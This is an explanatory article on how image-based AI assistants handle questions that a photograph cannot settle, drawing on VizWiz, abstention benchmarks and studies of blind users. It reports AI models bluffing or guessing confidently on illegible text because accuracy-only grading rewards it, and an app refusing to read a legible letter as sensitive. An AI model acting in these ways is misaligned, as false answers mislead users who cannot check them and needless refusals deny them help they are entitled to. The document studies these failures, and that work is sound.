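# How an AI that answers from images should act when the image cannot settle the question

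## The four possible responses and how to choose between them

A perception-grounded assistant is an AI system that should base its answers on an image, video, sound or sensor reading it is given. Many of these assistants use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. Most research on them is about how well they read their input. A smaller body of work covers unanswerable questions, which the input does not settle no matter how well it is read.

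Suppose a person photographs the front of a milk carton and asks for the use-by date, which is on the back. The assistant can guess by naming a date typical for fresh milk. It can abstain by replying that the photograph does not show the date. It can ask for another view, such as a photograph of the back. Or it can defer by passing the question to a person, perhaps a relative or a volunteer, who then decides.

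The person holding the carton cannot tell whether the AI read the answer from the image or guessed it. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) pointed out that users with visual impairments may act on an answer they probably cannot check themselves. Guessing can still be acceptable when a mistake would do almost no harm, as when the question is whether the carton would look nice on a shelf. The choice of response depends on why the image falls short, how likely the best answer is to be right, and how much harm a mistake would do.

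### How an image can fail to settle a question

Images fall short for different reasons, and the reason largely determines which response can help.

| Kind of insufficiency | With the carton | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No photograph arrived, or the file is blank | Sending the photograph |
| Wrong item | The photograph shows a different carton | Photographing the right one |
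| Degraded | Blur, glare or darkness hides the digits | A steadier or better-lit photograph |
| Blocked or out of frame | A thumb covers the date, or the date is on the far side | Moving the thumb or turning the carton |
| Not visible in principle | The person asks whether the milk tastes sour | Tasting it |
| False premise | The person asks about a date on a carton that has none | Correcting the question |

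Another photograph can help when the first is missing, blurred, blocked or of the wrong thing. No photograph can show how milk tastes, and if a carton has no date on it, repeatedly asking for new angles wastes the user's time.

Models detect some of these gaps better than others. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a test of 2,079 items, a little under half of them unanswerable, by damaging the images and documents in existing benchmarks or rewriting the questions. They examined one 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail, telling it to reason step by step and warning it about wrong answers. On exam-style questions with images, it abstained 78.5% of the time when the question was rewritten to ask for something the image could not supply. It abstained 43.3% of the time when they blurred or darkened the image or put bars across it, and 26.2% when they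 masked or cropped away the part that mattered. Each group has only 60 to 80 items, so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences between them are large.

Their explanation is that the model abstains when the input has an obvious fault, such as a question about an object that is not in the image, but tries to work out an answer when it has partial evidence. If that is right, the carton photographed from the wrong side is probably one of the harder cases, because the picture is sharp and the question is sensible.

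### When the image is sufficient and the model misreads it

A model can answer wrongly even when the image contains enough information, for example by reading a 3 as an 8 in a clearly visible date. A practical way to tell whether the image or the model caused the error is to ask whether a careful person could answer from the same picture alone.

Even strong models misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One task was to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbols. The 73% is a share of the failures on a test built from seed questions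 that had each already defeated at least one model, so it doesn't show how often an assistant misreads photographs in ordinary use.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It analyzed 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception errors, which involve properties explicitly present in the image, such as scale, geometry or the direction someone faces. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. The best of eight models scored 65.6% with three tries on *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes only questions that people have shown they can solve.

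An assistant that misreads a legible date needs to look again at the same photograph, perhaps enlarged, or needs a better model. Turning the carton would not help. The distinction between misreading a photograph and having one that lacks the answer also complicates scoring. A model that reads poorly may put the chance that it has read a legible date correctly at only 60%, and it may be right to decline. But the photograph did settle the question, so the user misses an answer that a better model would have given. Whitehead and colleagues focused on this uncertainty in the model more than on the intrinsic difficulty of the question. They also found that some of the questions on which their models abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable, so the two overlap in practice.

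### The decision rule

The choice between answering and abstaining has a simple solution once the costs have numbers. Give the assistant +1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let q be its confidence, meaning the probability that its best answer is right. Answering is then worth, on average,

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

Abstaining is worth zero. Answering is therefore the better choice only when (1 + c)q is greater than c, which is to say when

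q > c / (1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, c is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. At c = 4 the threshold is 80%, at c = 9 it is 90%, and at c = 100 it is just over 99%. Whitehead and colleagues scored models on visual questions with penalties of 1, 10 and 100. They left the choice of c to whoever deploys the system, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the setting.

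The rule is much older than vision-language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version that Chow published in 1970, in which a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller one. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. This is equivalent to the c = 4 case, where abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 5 points less, a ratio of 0.2. The paper also points out that the system doesn't need its exact confidence, only whether it is above or below the threshold.

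If the carton is turned slightly, part of the date shows at the edge, and the assistant is 60% confident of its best reading. Here c is 4 because someone might drink bad milk. The other figures are also invented for illustration.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0. If the assistant is 60% confident, guessing has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.0. Asking for another photograph inconveniences the user a little, so subtract, say, 0.1. If the new photograph raises confidence to 95% nine times in ten, and the assistant abstains otherwise, asking is worth 0.9 × (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) − 0.1 = 0.575. Deferring takes up another person's time, so subtract, say, 0.5. If that person is right 98% of the time, deferring is worth 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.40. Asking therefore has the highest expected value of the four responses.

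The ranking changes with the circumstances.

| Situation (c = 4) | Guess or answer | Abstain | Ask | Defer | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −1.00 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.40 | Ask |
| No better view exists | −1.00 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | Defer |
| No better view exists, and the person sees only the same photograph | −1.00 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | Abstain |
| A person costs 0.1 instead of 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.80 | Defer |
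| The first photograph already gives 95% confidence | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Answer |

With the other figures held fixed, asking is better than deferring if the new photograph succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, and better than abstaining if it succeeds more than about 13% of the time. Deferring becomes better than asking when the penalty for using a person's time is below 0.325. Asking first and deferring only if the second photograph fails is worth 0.615, more than any single response in the original case.

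Asking a human helps only if that person knows or can see something the assistant cannot, for instance because they are standing in the kitchen. The 98% in the third row depends on this condition. Someone who receives the same photograph, with the date rubbed off the carton, can only report that the date is illegible, which the assistant could have reported without asking.

Asking also assumes that the assistant will request a view that helps. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tested this with pairs of simple physics problems, in which a model had to decide whether it had enough evidence and, if not, which experiment to run next. Each pair differed by one change that altered the right choice, but six open models often repeated their earlier choice. The problems were idealised, so the result may not apply to cartons, but a model that makes the same request whatever it sees will not succeed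 nine times in ten.

These calculations all assume q is known, but in practice it is the hardest number to obtain. Madhusudhan and colleagues had models rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. On the exam-style image questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its lowest rating to only 14 of 253 unanswerable items, and raising the cut-off caught more of them but also discarded too many good answers. The ratings were more useful on long documents, where treating every rating of 4 or below as an abstention caught 76.6% of the unanswerable items while the model still answered about 60% of the answerable ones correctly.

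*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which adds a search for more evidence to the usual choice between answering and abstaining, measures how much a claim depends on the image without relying on self-reports. It averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the words of the claim when it has the image, then subtracts the same average for an entirely black image. A difference near zero suggests that the claim never depended on the image. Blacking out only the relevant region shows more precisely where the support comes from. The method needs the model's word probabilities, which Madhusudhan and colleagues could not get for GPT-5 or Claude.

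### Coverage, errors and false abstention

Judging an assistant over many questions takes at least three numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. The error rate, which researchers often call risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions, those the input does settle, that the assistant declines.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 photographs with questions, and 80 of the photographs settle the question. It answers 70 of those 80, getting 63 right and 7 wrong, and declines the other 10. Of the 20 unanswerable questions, it answers 5 and declines 15. Its coverage is 75%. Its error rate is 12 out of 75, or 16%, if an unsupported answer counts as an error even when it happens to be true. Its false abstention rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

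*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) shows, using 300 questions about videos, that reducing errors also reduces coverage. The experiment raised the confidence a model needed for its answer to count. The last three columns below give the average score per question, calculated by applying the scoring rule to the published figures.

| Confidence required | Coverage | Error among answered | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 4 | Score at c = 20 |
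|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% | 0.75 | −0.18 | −3.9 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 0.58 | 0.34 | −0.62 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | no answers, no errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best setting depends on the penalty for mistakes. With no penalty, the model should answer everything. At c = 4 the middle setting is best, and at c = 20 only the strictest is worth using. The 1.9% error rate comes from a single error in 52 answers, so the low end of the scale is uncertain.

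A model held to a very low error rate may be able to answer only a few questions. Whitehead and colleagues (2022) studied models that scored over 70% on a standard set of visual questions. When these models used their own output probabilities to decide when to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a 1% error rate. Adding a separate component trained to predict whether each answer was correct raised one model's coverage, the share of questions it could answer at that error rate, from 6.8% to 15.6%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still report coverage at a fixed error rate.

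A system that always refuses never gives a wrong answer. In tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues, a dummy system of this kind scored 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones. A low error rate, or a high rate of abstaining on unanswerable questions, therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of answerable questions the system declined. This matters in practice because training a model to decline can also teach it to decline questions it could have answered. Test sets therefore need both answerable and unanswerable questions. VizWiz, a collection of blind people's questions about their own photographs, marks which ones are unanswerable.

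### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers often rank models on accuracy alone, the percentage of all questions answered correctly. This is equivalent to setting c to zero in the decision rule, which makes the threshold c/(1 + c) zero too. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than saying that the evidence is insufficient.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a birthday. A model that doesn't know the date and guesses 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses ranks higher than one that abstains. The same article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a text-only test of factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini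 abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong.

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more careful model, does worse than it would by answering nothing, because more than half of its answers were wrong.

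*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that article, proves the general point that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models tuned to do well on such tests learn to bluff, much as students do in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

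The field already has special tests for made-up answers, but Kalai and colleagues think a few of these will achieve little while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They would rather change the main tests so that each question includes a confidence level t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. This is the same rule worked backwards, so a required confidence of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which vary too much between uses for one benchmark to capture. An arbitrary penalty is still fairer if the test-taker can see it, because no single model can be best for every purpose when the penalty is hidden.

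There is some evidence that stating the consequences of wrong answers changes how often a model abstains. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable exam-style questions under an ordinary prompt and on 41.7% when the prompt spelled out those consequences. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, but its accuracy fell further, from 68.3% to 61.8%. Both models evidently had some signal that a question was unanswerable and were not using it under the ordinary prompt, though even with the consequences stated they answered most of the questions they should have declined.

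Getting a model to follow a precise numerical target is harder. Earlier attempts to train one model for many targets failed because its behaviour hardly changed with the number in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how training normalises scores. The usual method samples a group of responses to the same question, scores them, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If a group contains only two scores, say one for right answers and one for wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty. A 9-point penalty for a mistake then changes the model no more than a 1-point penalty.

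He and colleagues dropped the division and rescaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not destabilise training. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their smaller model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target did control how the model behaved, but accuracy remained well short of the 90% requested. The shortfall was largest on a test of factual recall. The experiments used only text, so they don't show whether a model can learn the same control over questions about images.

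Better penalties would still not measure the value of asking the user for another view. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that asking a question is another way to signal uncertainty. But the tests of abstention on images that *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) surveys all score abstaining as a yes-or-no choice. On such a test, an assistant that asks the user to turn the carton round can score no higher than one that declines to answer, although in the worked example the request is worth 0.575 and the refusal 0.

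## Photographs taken by blind people

Much of what researchers know about unanswerable questions about images comes from VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011. A blind user took a photograph, recorded a question about it, and got a reply from crowd workers or from people reached through Facebook, Twitter or email. The app collected 72,205 questions over four years. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned part of this collection into a public dataset, using only questions whose senders had agreed to share them.

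Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that the release contained no voices. Reviewers removed pictures that could identify someone, including prescriptions, addressed mail and some blurry pictures that software might sharpen. The remaining 31,173 questions therefore probably understate how often blind people ask about medicines and letters.

Ten crowd workers then gave new answers to each question. They could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, for example all black or too blurry, or "unanswerable" if the image did not contain the answer. Workers gave the label "unsuitable image" to a question about what type of pills someone had, and "unanswerable" to a question about an expiration date. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten replies were one of these two labels. The proportions are similar in an updated release, where 27% of the training questions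 and 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026).

### How firm the "unanswerable" label is

The 28% figure depends on the definition of "unanswerable". When Gurari and colleagues sorted the same questions by the type of answer they led to, 34.6% were unanswerable. If five workers read "12 June" in a faint stamp and the other five decline to answer, the half-or-more rule marks the question unanswerable, even though the five who read the date may be right. A model that reads the date correctly then loses a point for failing to abstain.

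The workers often disagreed about ordinary answers too. The most popular answer came from more than three of the ten workers on 73% of the questions, from exactly three on 15.5% and from exactly two on about 10%. These figures are based on exact wording, so they understate agreement. Still, one worker's answers were only 75% accurate when scored against those of the other nine.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than missing evidence. The most common question was "What is this?", and "milk" and "a carton" can both be fair answers. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) describes a later dataset, VQA-AnswerTherapy, which marks the part of the image that each differing answer is based on. Viewers also differ in what they know. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) gives the example of a picture that shows only the trunk of a tree. Most people cannot name the species, but somebody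 might.

The label therefore means that about five or more of ten sighted strangers could not answer the question. This is a weaker claim than that the image cannot settle the question, however well it is read. Keeping the vote count, so that ten out of ten weighs more than five out of ten, would make test scores more trustworthy for images near the cutoff.

The two labels also give the user little guidance on what to do next. Davis separates 13 kinds of unanswerable question and suggests different replies. For a hidden or indistinct detail, Davis distinguishes "I don't think it's possible to tell" from "I can't judge"; the second reply leaves open the possibility that someone else could.

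### Why these questions differ from benchmark questions

Most earlier datasets used good pictures from the web, often with questions written by people looking at them. Someone who can see a picture seldom asks about an object that isn't there. Davis points out that a system trained only on answerable questions will always produce an answer, because every training example had one.

Researchers tried to fix this by adding unanswerable questions artificially. Some paired a picture with a question from a different picture. Others paired a question with a similar scene that didn't fit it, such as "Why is the ground wet?" with a picture of dry ground. Blind photographers run into other problems, such as a finger over the lens, poor light, or a label facing away. Their recorded questions are also sometimes missing the first words, as in "Sell by or use by date of this carton of milk".

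Gurari and colleagues tested whether a detector built for artificial mismatches would work on the real ones in VizWiz. It scored 30.6 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a system ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones. A random ranking would score about the same, because roughly three in ten questions are unanswerable. A model trained on VizWiz scored 71.7, and one that saw only the image, without the question, scored 64. The photograph alone is evidently often enough to show that a question can't be answered, so VizWiz is a weaker test of the harder case, in which the picture is sharp but doesn't contain the answer.

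### What recent models do with the photographs

*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on 512 VizWiz questions, 346 answerable and 166 unanswerable. Under an ordinary prompt, the five models reported in detail declined only 11% to 25% of the unanswerable questions and almost none of the answerable ones.

The researchers then changed how the models chose their words. An existing technique, contrastive decoding, compares the model's predictions with and without the image and favours words that the image supports. Zhang and colleagues found that it can also cancel an instruction permitting the model to abstain. Without a clear image, the model often responds to that instruction even more strongly, and subtracting its prediction subtracts the inclination to abstain. Their version scores each candidate word as

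g + w(c − r),

where g is its log-probability with the image and the permission to abstain, c is the same with the image but no permission, r has neither, and w sets the strength of the correction. The permission then keeps its full effect. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last column gives the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns.

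| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary prompt | 27 of 166 (16%) | 1 of 346 (0.3%) | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, new method | 129 of 166 (78%) | 88 of 346 (25%) | 5.0 |
| InternVL3.5, ordinary prompt | 18 of 166 (11%) | 1 of 346 (0.3%) | −38.1 |
| InternVL3.5, new method | 95 of 166 (57%) | 41 of 346 (12%) | −34.0 |
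| LLaVA-Mistral, ordinary prompt | 42 of 166 (25%) | 7 of 346 (2%) | −45.7 |
| LLaVA-Mistral, new method | 150 of 166 (90%) | 199 of 346 (58%) | −9.0 |

A system that refused every question would score zero, which is higher than every row except the second. That row, Qwen3-VL, scores above zero only by refusing a quarter of the questions it should have answered. The rows for the new method combine two changes, the permission and the new scoring, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra abstention to the permission.

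Larger commercial models identify what is in blind people's photographs more accurately, but they still make more errors when the pictures are poor. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. The best model on clean photographs identified 98% of the products correctly. GPT-4.1, the best on flawed photographs, identified 75% of the products in them, and 69% when a photograph had several flaws. The researchers kept only pictures in which people could identify the product, so these errors were on questions that the image could settle. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

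### Guesses and refusals in daily use

Benchmarks don't measure what happens when someone relies on the answer. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app running GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph and let people ask follow-up questions. Its initial descriptions contained no invented details 92% of the time.

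The app did worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626, of which the researchers judged 549 answerable. The app answered 57% of those fully correctly, gave some false information on 22% and abstained on 11%. On questions about text, it gave some false information on 35% and abstained on 18%.

When the app's model declined to read text, it was usually because it treated the content as sensitive, even though the photograph showed the answer. It refused to read one participant's letter but read another's aloud, including salary details. When text was illegible, it tended to guess confidently instead of saying that the photograph couldn't settle the question. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

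Blind users often cannot tell whether an error comes from a bad photograph or a bad prediction. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that they tended to blame their own aim or lighting for minor errors. One participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) trusted text read from packages because they assumed the app "would not invent information".

Refusing to answer without explaining why also burdens users. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI description tools. Respondents usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes. Only six were very or extremely confident that they knew why a rejected photograph was not good enough. One respondent, noting that many users have been blind since birth, wanted the tool to explain how to fix the photograph. An assistant can do this only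 if it knows what is wrong with the photograph.

### How users catch errors

*Misfitting With AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 blind and low-vision people about how they check an answer. Some use touch or sound. One participant shook cans to tell beans from corn, and another knew by the feel of the wrapping that a supposed ice pop was corn on the cob. After an app read out an office phone extension, one person called it and reached a colleague. Others run the same picture through a second app, but this left one person unsure whether an object was a clock or a hat.

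Several participants first tried a tool on things they already knew. One took Be My AI, the AI describer in the Be My Eyes app, to a familiar bar, where it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. People can use such tests to decide which tasks to trust a tool with, but not to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind people tried to spot a recognition app's mistakes in their own homes. They caught about half, according to Garg and colleagues. In the survey, more than half of respondents said they checked product descriptions with a sighted person rarely or less often.

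### What wording of uncertainty helps

Users don't agree on how an assistant should express doubt. A participant in the diary study wanted it to say that it couldn't be sure, but also to say what the object probably was. In *Misfitting With AI*, one person wanted a percentage so they would know when to find a human reader. Another preferred words such as "possible", placed at the exact part of the document in doubt. A third objected that a model has no original to compare its reading with, so any figure it gives rests on its own measurements. Madhusudhan and colleagues found weak self-ratings, which gives that objection some support.

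Confident wording can itself mislead. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. One participant judged a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", though that description was among those with the most factual errors.

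They instead showed participants where models disagree. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models, and merged them into a summary of agreements and disagreements. Participants reported an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image with a single description and 2.62 with the merged version. Across the study, correctly identified errors and speculation rose from 18 to 91, while false alarms rose from 5 to 13. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the variations.

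The gain is large, but disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of error. One participant distrusted a correct detail because only some models had mentioned it, and models that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. Only two participants ranked verbal grades of agreement, such as "moderately supported", first, while five preferred counts by model, four preferred percentages and four preferred no indicator. Verbal grades describe how many models agree, whereas a statement that the last digit is under a thumb gives the user a specific reason for doubt and a hint about what to change.

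When a question goes beyond what the picture shows, an assistant can report the visible evidence. A Be My AI user in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman". But a participant in the diary study was frustrated by refusals to describe emotion, gender or eye colour, and wanted best-effort estimates with caveats. Giving the visible detail first and marking any estimate as a guess would serve both users.

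### When users turn to a person

Blind people already refer some questions to sighted people. Be My Eyes connects them to sighted volunteers by live video, and Aira connects them to trained interpreters. Half of the 86 respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey used such services at least weekly to identify products, and 46 leaned towards human help when safety mattered most.

When personal privacy mattered most, 48 people preferred to use only AI, in many cases to avoid discussing something embarrassing with a stranger. But 40 leaned towards a human when the concern was what happens to their data. Deferring to a human therefore takes the helper's time and can also expose something the user wants to keep private. Someone with a pregnancy test may rather take five more photographs than show it to a volunteer, so an assistant should offer to pass the question on and let the user decide.

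### Medicine labels, expiry dates and street crossings

Medicine labels are hard to photograph, and misreading one can cause serious harm. In the survey, 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read one. In the diary study, GPT-4o sometimes got doses wrong, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 medicine packages photographed for VizWiz, of which only 46% were legible. Their respondents also complained that tools miss instructions that run round a curved bottle.

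If stating a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as stating a right one is good, the decision rule requires more than 95% confidence. The assistant may be that confident about the drug's name but not its strength. It should then read out the name, say that it cannot make out the strength, and ask for another photograph. If the strength is still unreadable, a pharmacist can check the prescription record. Refusing to read a legible label because it carries the patient's name would be a false abstention.

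If the expiry date is on the far side of the package, as in the carton example, the assistant should say that no date is visible on this side. Even a legible date can be ambiguous. For one participant in *Misfitting With AI*, an app read "10/01" as October 1st when the date on the document was January 10th. Unless something else on the package shows whether the day or the month comes first, the assistant should give the digits as printed and mention both possible dates.

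Street crossings appear only briefly in these studies. One diary participant tested the app on a crossing light, and a participant in *Say It My Way* did not trust such a tool for moving from one area to another. Nearly a third of the app's answers about where things were contained errors, which supports that caution. A photograph may show that the signal was green when it was taken, but not whether it is still green a few seconds later or whether a car is coming from outside the frame. An assistant can report the colour in the photograph, but it should decline to say that it is safe to cross. A second photograph would be out of date just as quickly, so someone at the kerb who can watch the traffic is a better source.

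## Asking the user for a better view

Blind users want to know how to fix a poor photograph. Researchers have tested whether models can suggest a change that would bring the answer into view, such as turning a carton around, and have trained models to do this.

### Early tests of camera directions

In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models a photograph and a question and asked how the user should move the camera. The models could choose left, right, up, down, "leave it where it is" or "none of these". "Leave it where it is" was correct when the photograph already showed the answer, and "none of these" was correct when no movement would help.

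The researchers started with about 1,400 VizWiz questions that crowd workers had marked unanswerable. Twenty-six annotators decided whether moving the camera might help, and four more people checked the labels. In the end, 291 questions were labeled as needing a move in one of the four directions, and 230 as ones to give up on. The researchers dropped the rest, because people disagreed or the photograph needed something else, such as zooming or better light. Moving the camera in one of the four directions was thus the agreed remedy for only about one in five of the unanswerable questions. The researchers then added 300 photographs that already showed the answer, for a total of 821 test items.

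GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, chose correctly on 60% of the items but on only 19% of those where the camera needed to move. Random guessing among the six options would score about 17%. The overall score is a poor measure of whether a model can suggest the right move, because a model that never suggested one but sorted the other photographs perfectly would have scored 65%.

The researchers made training data from good photographs in which people had marked where the answer was. They cropped away part of the relevant object and asked a model the question again. If the model had answered correctly before and now failed, the training label was to move the camera towards the missing part. If it still answered correctly, the label was to leave the camera alone. They also paired questions with unrelated photographs, as examples where no movement would help. This method means nobody has to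 label directions by hand.

After training, the larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models suggested the correct move for 43% of the photographs that needed one, up from 1%. Its overall accuracy rose from 53% to 63%. Both models are now long out of date. The test also compared each suggestion only with a label and never showed the model the photograph that would have resulted.

### How ProactiveBench works

*ProactiveBench* (De Min and colleagues, March 2026) shows the model the result of its request. The model sees an image and chooses from a list that contains four possible answers, an option to say it cannot tell, and one or more requests for a better view. If it makes a request that applies, it receives the image that the request would have produced and chooses again. The researchers built the test from seven existing datasets in which they could pair an uninformative view with a clear one.

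| Source dataset | What the model sees first | Request that helps | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROD | An object completely hidden behind blocks or cardboard | Move the obstacle left or right | 14 |
| VSOD | A video frame in which someone blocks the camera's view | Wait, or rewind | As many as there are frames |
| MVP-N | A product from an uninformative angle | Turn the product or move the camera | About 3 on average |
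| ImageNet-C | A badly corrupted picture | The one quality fix, out of four offered, that suits the damage | 4 |
| QuickDraw | The first stroke of a sketch | Add more detail | Depends on the number of strokes |
| ChangeIt | The start of a tutorial video | Wait, or rewind | As many as there are frames |
| MS-COCO | A photograph with part of the object cropped away | Move the camera, or step back | 3 to 5 |

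Formally, this is a sequential decision process. At turn t the model receives the question q and the current state s_t, which consists of an image and the currently valid options. It picks an action, and if that action is a request, the test returns the next state s_{t+1}. In the standard version the model sees only the current image and has no record of earlier turns. The options can change between turns. For example, a model cannot rewind from the first frame of a tutorial, and a camera direction can disappear from the list once there is nothing more to see that way.

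An episode ends when the model answers, abstains, or runs out of requests. Only a correct answer counts as a success. De Min and colleagues report accuracy and the average number of requests per sample.

Some questions could be answered from the first image. To remove these samples, the researchers ran all 22 models on the first image alone and discarded any sample that at least six models got right. This cut the test from 17,909 samples to 7,557 and average first-turn accuracy from 32.5% to 6.4%. The filter removed more than three-quarters of the corrupted images, since models could often recognise the object despite the damage.

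The filter used the same 22 models that were later tested, so their low scores on first images partly result from the selection. It also removed most of the cases in which the first image was good enough, so the test can't measure how often a model asks for a better view it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues' older test could measure this because it included 300 answerable photographs.

### One hidden-object episode

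In one ROD sample, red blocks completely hide an object in the first image. The question is what the blocks are hiding, and the possible answers are a screwdriver, a banana, a vase and a spatula. The model can also say that it cannot tell, or ask for someone to move the blocks left or right.

Suppose the object is a vase. A model that immediately answers "vase" still fails, because the researchers count every answer to the first image as wrong. Abstaining also ends the episode without success. If the model asks for the blocks to move left, it gets a new image with them shifted slightly. It can answer as soon as it recognises the vase, or keep asking. After seven moves in the same direction, the vase is in full view. Further moves bring the blocks back across it from the other side, and the episode ends after 14 moves.

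The model may have to ask more than once, because one move may reveal only an edge of what it needs to see. It also has to keep track of its earlier requests. Otherwise it can ask the user to move left, then right, and end up with the original view.

### What the 22 models did

The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that the models' average accuracy was 79.8% when researchers showed them the clear view straight away, and 17.5% when they had to ask for it. On the hidden objects, the figures were 98.3% and 8.2%. The models could recognise almost all of these objects once they were visible, so poor recognition doesn't explain the drop.

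Larger models didn't score higher in this version of the test. InternVL3 scored 27.1% with 1 billion parameters and 12.7% with 8 billion. The older LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion, scored 24.8%, while the newer LLaVA-OV, with 72 billion, scored 13%. OpenAI's o4-mini did best at 34.0%.

The commercial models' scores need careful interpretation. On the cropped MS-COCO photographs, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were right more than 90% of the time while making almost no requests, and De Min and colleagues suspect that these well-known pictures were in the training data. The average also weights the seven datasets equally, although the published percentages imply that the filter left only about 42 samples from VSOD. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 17.5% and 79.8% is far too large for either problem to explain.

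De Min and colleagues also ran a version without a list of options, in which a second language model judged whether the first reply contained a useful request. None of the 17 open models made a useful request on more than 11% of the samples. This version is closer to ordinary use, because a list of options may prompt requests that a model would not otherwise make.

### Asking often without recognising the gap

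Some models made far more requests than others. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OV was more than twice as likely to make a request as the 7-billion-parameter version, and it scored higher. This might suggest that the smaller model was better at noticing what the image lacked.

The researchers checked this by replacing the useful requests with useless ones from other datasets. For example, a model looking at an unfinished sketch might be offered the option of rewinding the video. A model that chooses requests by identifying what is missing should stop choosing them when none could help.

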